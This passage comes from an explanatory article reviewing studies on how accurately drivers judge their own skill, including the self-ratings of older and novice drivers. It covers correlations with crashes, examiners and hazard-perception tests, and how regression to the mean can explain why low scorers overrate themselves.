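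The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the variation in drivers' records is due to luck. Among Burg's drivers, differences in expected accident rates account for only about 19 percent of the variance in three years of records. Even if every driver had known their expected rate exactly, the correlation between those rates and the records would be the square root of that share, or 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. For a single year of records, it would be only 0.27.

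Real drivers know much less than this. If their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with their expected crash rates, the correlation with one year of crash records would be about 0.08. A researcher would need more than 1,000 drivers to have a good chance of detecting it.

The largest recent study, *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026), had a sample of about that size and shows the same problem. It analyzed data on 2,372 people in the Netherlands who had learned to drive partly on simulators, though many of the comparisons cover fewer people. Kuipers works for the company that supplied the data and the training program. Drivers who thought they were more skilled than others were no less likely to report an accident in their first year with a license (the correlation was −0.02). The simulator's scores for safety and driving skill didn't predict accidents either,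 with correlations of 0.00 and −0.01.

### Examiners and expert observers

A driving test avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't depend on rare events. Drivers' self-ratings can be higher or lower than an examiner's marks, and they can also rank the drivers in a different order. If every driver rates himself one point higher than the examiner does, the correlation is perfect, even though either the drivers are all too generous or the examiner is too strict.

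In *How accurately do drivers evaluate their own driving behavior?*, Amado, Arikan and colleagues (2014) sent 158 men aged 19 to 63 on a 45-kilometer drive that took about 80 minutes. An expert in the car recorded their errors and violations. Afterward the expert and the driver each filled in a questionnaire about the man's driving. The expert's answers had low to moderate correlations with the drivers', mainly for errors and for violations involving speed and traffic lights.

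Amado and colleagues also found that 94.8 percent of the drivers rated their performance better than the observer did. That is a larger majority than in any of the surveys, but a strict enough observer could give every driver a lower rating than they gave themselves. The correlations are more informative because they would not change if the observer took a point off everyone's score.

A small German study shows how far self-ratings can diverge from driving-test results. In *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance*, Schlueter, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) had 17 healthy older drivers and 12 stroke patients drive an 18-kilometer route. Each driver then graded their own drive from 1 (very good) to 6 (unsatisfactory), and an expert who did not know which drivers had had strokes graded it on the same scale.

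Among the healthy drivers, 2 graded themselves more than half a grade better than the expert did, and 8 graded themselves more than half a grade worse. Among the stroke patients, 5 overrated themselves and none underrated themselves. Yet the patients' grades had a correlation of 0.62 with the expert's, compared with 0.23 for the healthy drivers. The patients' grades were generally too high but better reflected which of them drove well, although with so few people the difference between the correlations could easily be chance.

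The healthy drivers had volunteered after reading newspaper articles, and the expert considered all of them fit to drive, so they may have been unusually good. Still, if one study found that 12 percent of healthy drivers overrated themselves and another found that 95 percent did, the two are very unlikely to have measured the same thing. The share of drivers who overrate themselves depends on the scale, the observer and who agrees to take part.

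The largest comparisons between drivers' self-ratings and examiners' ratings come from driving tests. *Finnish novice drivers' competences* (Mynttinen, 2010) describes studies in which candidates rated their own competence in areas such as vehicle control and economical driving, and examiners then rated them in the same areas. Each range in the table spans the results for the different areas.

| Candidates | Number | Passed the test | Overrated themselves | Agreed with the examiner |
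|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,739 | 80% | about 30% | 40–50% |
| Netherlands | 239 | 56% | about 50% | 40–50% |
| Sweden | 805 | 64% | 58–70% | 25–35% |

In the Finnish figures, 20 to 30 percent of candidates underrated themselves, nearly as many as overrated themselves. The candidates were far from universally overconfident, even though half were 18 or younger, a group often accused of overconfidence. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because the candidates were not comparing themselves with anyone.

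Finns may have done better because they had practice. Self-assessment had been part of the Finnish driving test since 2000, and the examiner discussed any differences with the candidate afterward, which gave learners a reason to be honest. In Sweden the procedure was an experiment. Candidates there rated how confident they were of performing each task successfully on a ten-point scale, while examiners chose between poor, mediocre and good. The researchers had to convert one scale into the other, which could account for some of the apparent overrating.

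Older drivers' mistakes about their own ability look more serious. Wood, Lacherez and Anstey, in *Not all older adults have insight into their driving abilities*, recruited 270 people aged 70 to 88 through the electoral roll and gave them a standard road test. The assessors rated 47 of them as potentially unsafe, and about 31 of these had described their own driving as good to excellent. Drivers who made errors so serious that the instructor had to take control of the car rated themselves no lower than the others did.

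Marottoli and Richardson also found no association between self-ratings and performance on a road test, but only 35 of their drivers took it. In a group that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a relationship as strong as those in some other studies.

### Spotting hazards

Hazard-perception tests measure how early a driver notices that a traffic situation is becoming dangerous. In *Are Older Drivers’ Perceptions Of Their Driving Ability Accurately Reflected In Performance*, Sullivan, Smith and colleagues gave one to 98 people aged 65 to 90 in and around Brisbane, Australia. The participants watched real traffic filmed from the driver's seat and touched the screen when they saw a conflict coming, such as a turning car that would soon force the vehicle ahead to brake. The researchers cite several studies in which people who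 reacted faster on such tests had fewer crashes.

The participants also compared themselves with other Brisbane drivers on a scale from 1 (the bottom 10 percent) to 11 (the top 10 percent). The midpoint, 6, meant that half of drivers were more skillful and half were less. On average, the participants gave themselves 8.1 for overall skill and 8.9 for hazard perception.

Those ratings of hazard perception had almost no relationship with reaction times. The correlation was 0.05, and the people who rated themselves higher were very slightly slower. Ratings of overall skill had a correlation of 0.15 with faster reactions, but this was not statistically significant. After the test, Sullivan and colleagues showed the participants ten clips from it and asked how quickly they thought they had responded to each. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.10 with their actual speed.

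A faulty test does not explain this result, because reaction times were consistent from one scene to the next and had a correlation of 0.46 with age, with older people tending to react more slowly. The participants seem to have been unaware of this decline. They rated people of their own age, sex and experience above the average Brisbane driver in hazard perception, though below themselves.

These results are harder to explain as reasonable judgment than a large majority rating themselves above the median. Benoît and Dubra showed that reasonable people can rank themselves highly if they have encouraging but uncertain evidence, but then the people with the most encouraging evidence should also perform best. The Brisbane drivers' ratings of their own hazard perception had a standard deviation of nearly two steps on the scale, each worth roughly ten percentile points. If those differences reflected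 good evidence, the ratings should have had a correlation of about 0.5 with performance. The drivers may have had evidence about something the test doesn't measure.

Horswill, Sullivan and colleagues (2013), in *How realistic are older drivers' ratings of their driving ability?*, also report no significant relationship between older drivers' ratings and their hazard perception. A larger study by Horswill, Anstey and colleagues, *Older drivers' insight into their hazard perception ability*, tested 307 drivers aged 65 to 96 and found no significant relationship either. With that many drivers, any correlation above about 0.11 would have been statistically significant.

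The lack of insight matters because many countries rely on older people to decide for themselves when to drive less. Sullivan and colleagues asked participants what they would do if someone suggested that they restrict or give up driving, and 66 percent said they would assess their own ability and make their own decision.

### Why low scorers overrate themselves most

In the study by Amado and colleagues, the drivers who overrated themselves most tended to commit more errors and violations, and the observer tended to consider them unsafe. Kruger and Dunning made this kind of result famous in 1999 with tests in other fields. They argued that incompetent people lack the skills they would need to recognize their incompetence.

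Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, offered a simpler explanation that combines regression to the mean with the better-than-average effect. Suppose 100 drivers take a road test and guess their percentiles, and their guesses are unrelated to their scores. If the drivers are ranked by score and split into quarters, each quarter will have the same average guess. The table shows the average number of percentile points by which each quarter would overrate itself.

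| Result on the test | Actual average percentile | Guesses average 50 | Guesses average 70 | Guesses average 70 and partly follow performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | 12.5 | +37.5 | +57.5 | +46.3 |
| Second-worst quarter | 37.5 | +12.5 | +32.5 | +28.8 |
| Second-best quarter | 62.5 | −12.5 | +7.5 | +11.3 |
| Best quarter | 87.5 | −37.5 | −17.5 | −6.3 |

If the guesses average 50, the worst drivers overrate themselves by as much as the best underrate themselves. If everyone guesses 20 points higher, the worst drivers seem to overrate themselves greatly and the best seem to underrate themselves slightly, although all of them know equally little about their own skill. The pattern remains in the last column, which assumes that drivers have a little insight, so that a driver who is 10 points better guesses 3 points higher.

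When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect from their results, the errors of high and low scorers were no longer lopsided. They also looked for differences in self-insight that could explain the errors, as Kruger and Dunning had proposed, and found none. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to make the mistake of ignoring their own estimates of how well the others had done when they judged how they compared with the group.

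Errors in the test add to the effect. A driver who misjudges one intersection during an 80-minute drive may get a worse mark than his usual driving deserves. If he rates his usual driving accurately, he will seem to overrate himself.

Regression also complicates a finding in Mynttinen's records of 440,472 Finns who passed the driving test at their first attempt between 2000 and 2009. Candidates who agreed more closely with their examiners tended to get higher marks. If most candidates give themselves good marks, those who deserve good marks will agree with the examiner whether or not they have any insight into their driving, so the finding may not mean that insight makes people better drivers.

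Wood and colleagues found that the drivers whose self-ratings most exceeded their results on the road were more likely to report a crash in the previous five years. Bad driving alone could explain this link between overconfidence and crashes, because the gap between rating and result is larger for people who drive badly, even if they are no more confident than anyone else.

Regression can explain why unsafe drivers overrate themselves more than good drivers do, but the unsafe drivers' ratings are still too high.

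### Skilled drivers who crash

Whether a driver overrates himself can depend on whether researchers measure skill or safety. The racing drivers in Williams and O'Neill's study had more crashes than matched drivers. Many people had expected the opposite, including an editor of the magazine *Road & Track*, who had written that licensed racers were far safer than "ordinary chaps". According to *Driver Behavior*, the belief that skilled drivers are safe led to proposals for a "Master Driver's License" that would give them special privileges, and the American traffic safety agency considered the idea for a time.

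Young drivers have sharper eyesight and faster reactions than older ones, but 20-year-olds have about six times as many severe crashes per mile as 40-year-olds. Researchers who photographed passing cars and traced their owners found that younger drivers drove faster and followed more closely.

Training can raise drivers' opinion of their skill without a matching improvement in the skill itself. In a 1996 experiment, Gregersen trained 53 learner drivers in one of two ways. Some practiced a driving skill, while the others had training meant to show them the limits of their ability. The group that practiced the skill then estimated their skill more highly but did not perform better. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance. But unlike studies that only compare ratings with test results, it tested the effect of changing the training.

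Extensive training doesn't seem to stop drivers from ranking themselves above their peers. *Do expert drivers have a reduced illusion of superiority?* (Waylen, Horswill and colleagues, 2004) compared expert police drivers with novice police drivers. The researchers expected the experts to be more realistic, since experts usually monitor their own performance more closely. But the experts rated themselves above equally qualified drivers to almost exactly the same degree as the novices did (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations). An expert who says he drives better than the public is probably right, but the typical expert can't be better than the typical driver with the same qualifications.

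The Dutch simulator study tested a different kind of training, about four hours of practice in looking for hazards. Of the students who had this training, 64 percent passed their driving exam on the first attempt, compared with 52 percent of the others. But in their first year with a license, the two groups reported the same number of violations and about the same number of accidents. The researchers didn't assign students to the training at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

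### Do confident drivers take more risks?

*Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* reports on 1,058 young Finns chosen at random from the license register. Those who gave themselves high ratings for perceptual-motor skills, such as controlling the car and reacting fast, reported more ordinary and aggressive traffic violations but fewer errors and lapses of attention or memory. Those who rated their safety skills highly reported fewer violations of both kinds, as well as fewer errors and lapses.

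The first group may not have been overrating themselves. They said they handled a car well and made fewer mistakes, which is consistent. They also said they broke the rules more, as they might if they used their skill to drive faster. But all of this comes from one questionnaire, and a person who doesn't like to admit faults would report both high skill and few errors.

Kuipers and colleagues similarly found that drivers who thought they were more skilled than others tended to commit more violations. The correlation was 0.15 for the first year after getting a license and 0.33 for the most recent year. Confident drivers also drove farther, which gave them more opportunities to break the rules, but in the first year this would account for only about 0.04 of the 0.15.

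Students who drove more cautiously on the simulator, keeping larger safety margins, later reported fewer violations in their first year of driving (a correlation of −0.17). Simulator scores for driving skill were almost unrelated to reported violations (0.04).

These correlations don't show that confidence causes risky driving. Kuipers and colleagues added the question about other drivers only in 2023, when many participants had been driving for years, so the ratings often came after the violations. Drivers who speed and get away with it may conclude that they are skillful. Participants also reported fewer errors in their most recent year of driving than in their first, even though their average violation score rose from 1.97 to 2.69. Making fewer errors could easily lead them to think of themselves as better drivers despite the added violations.
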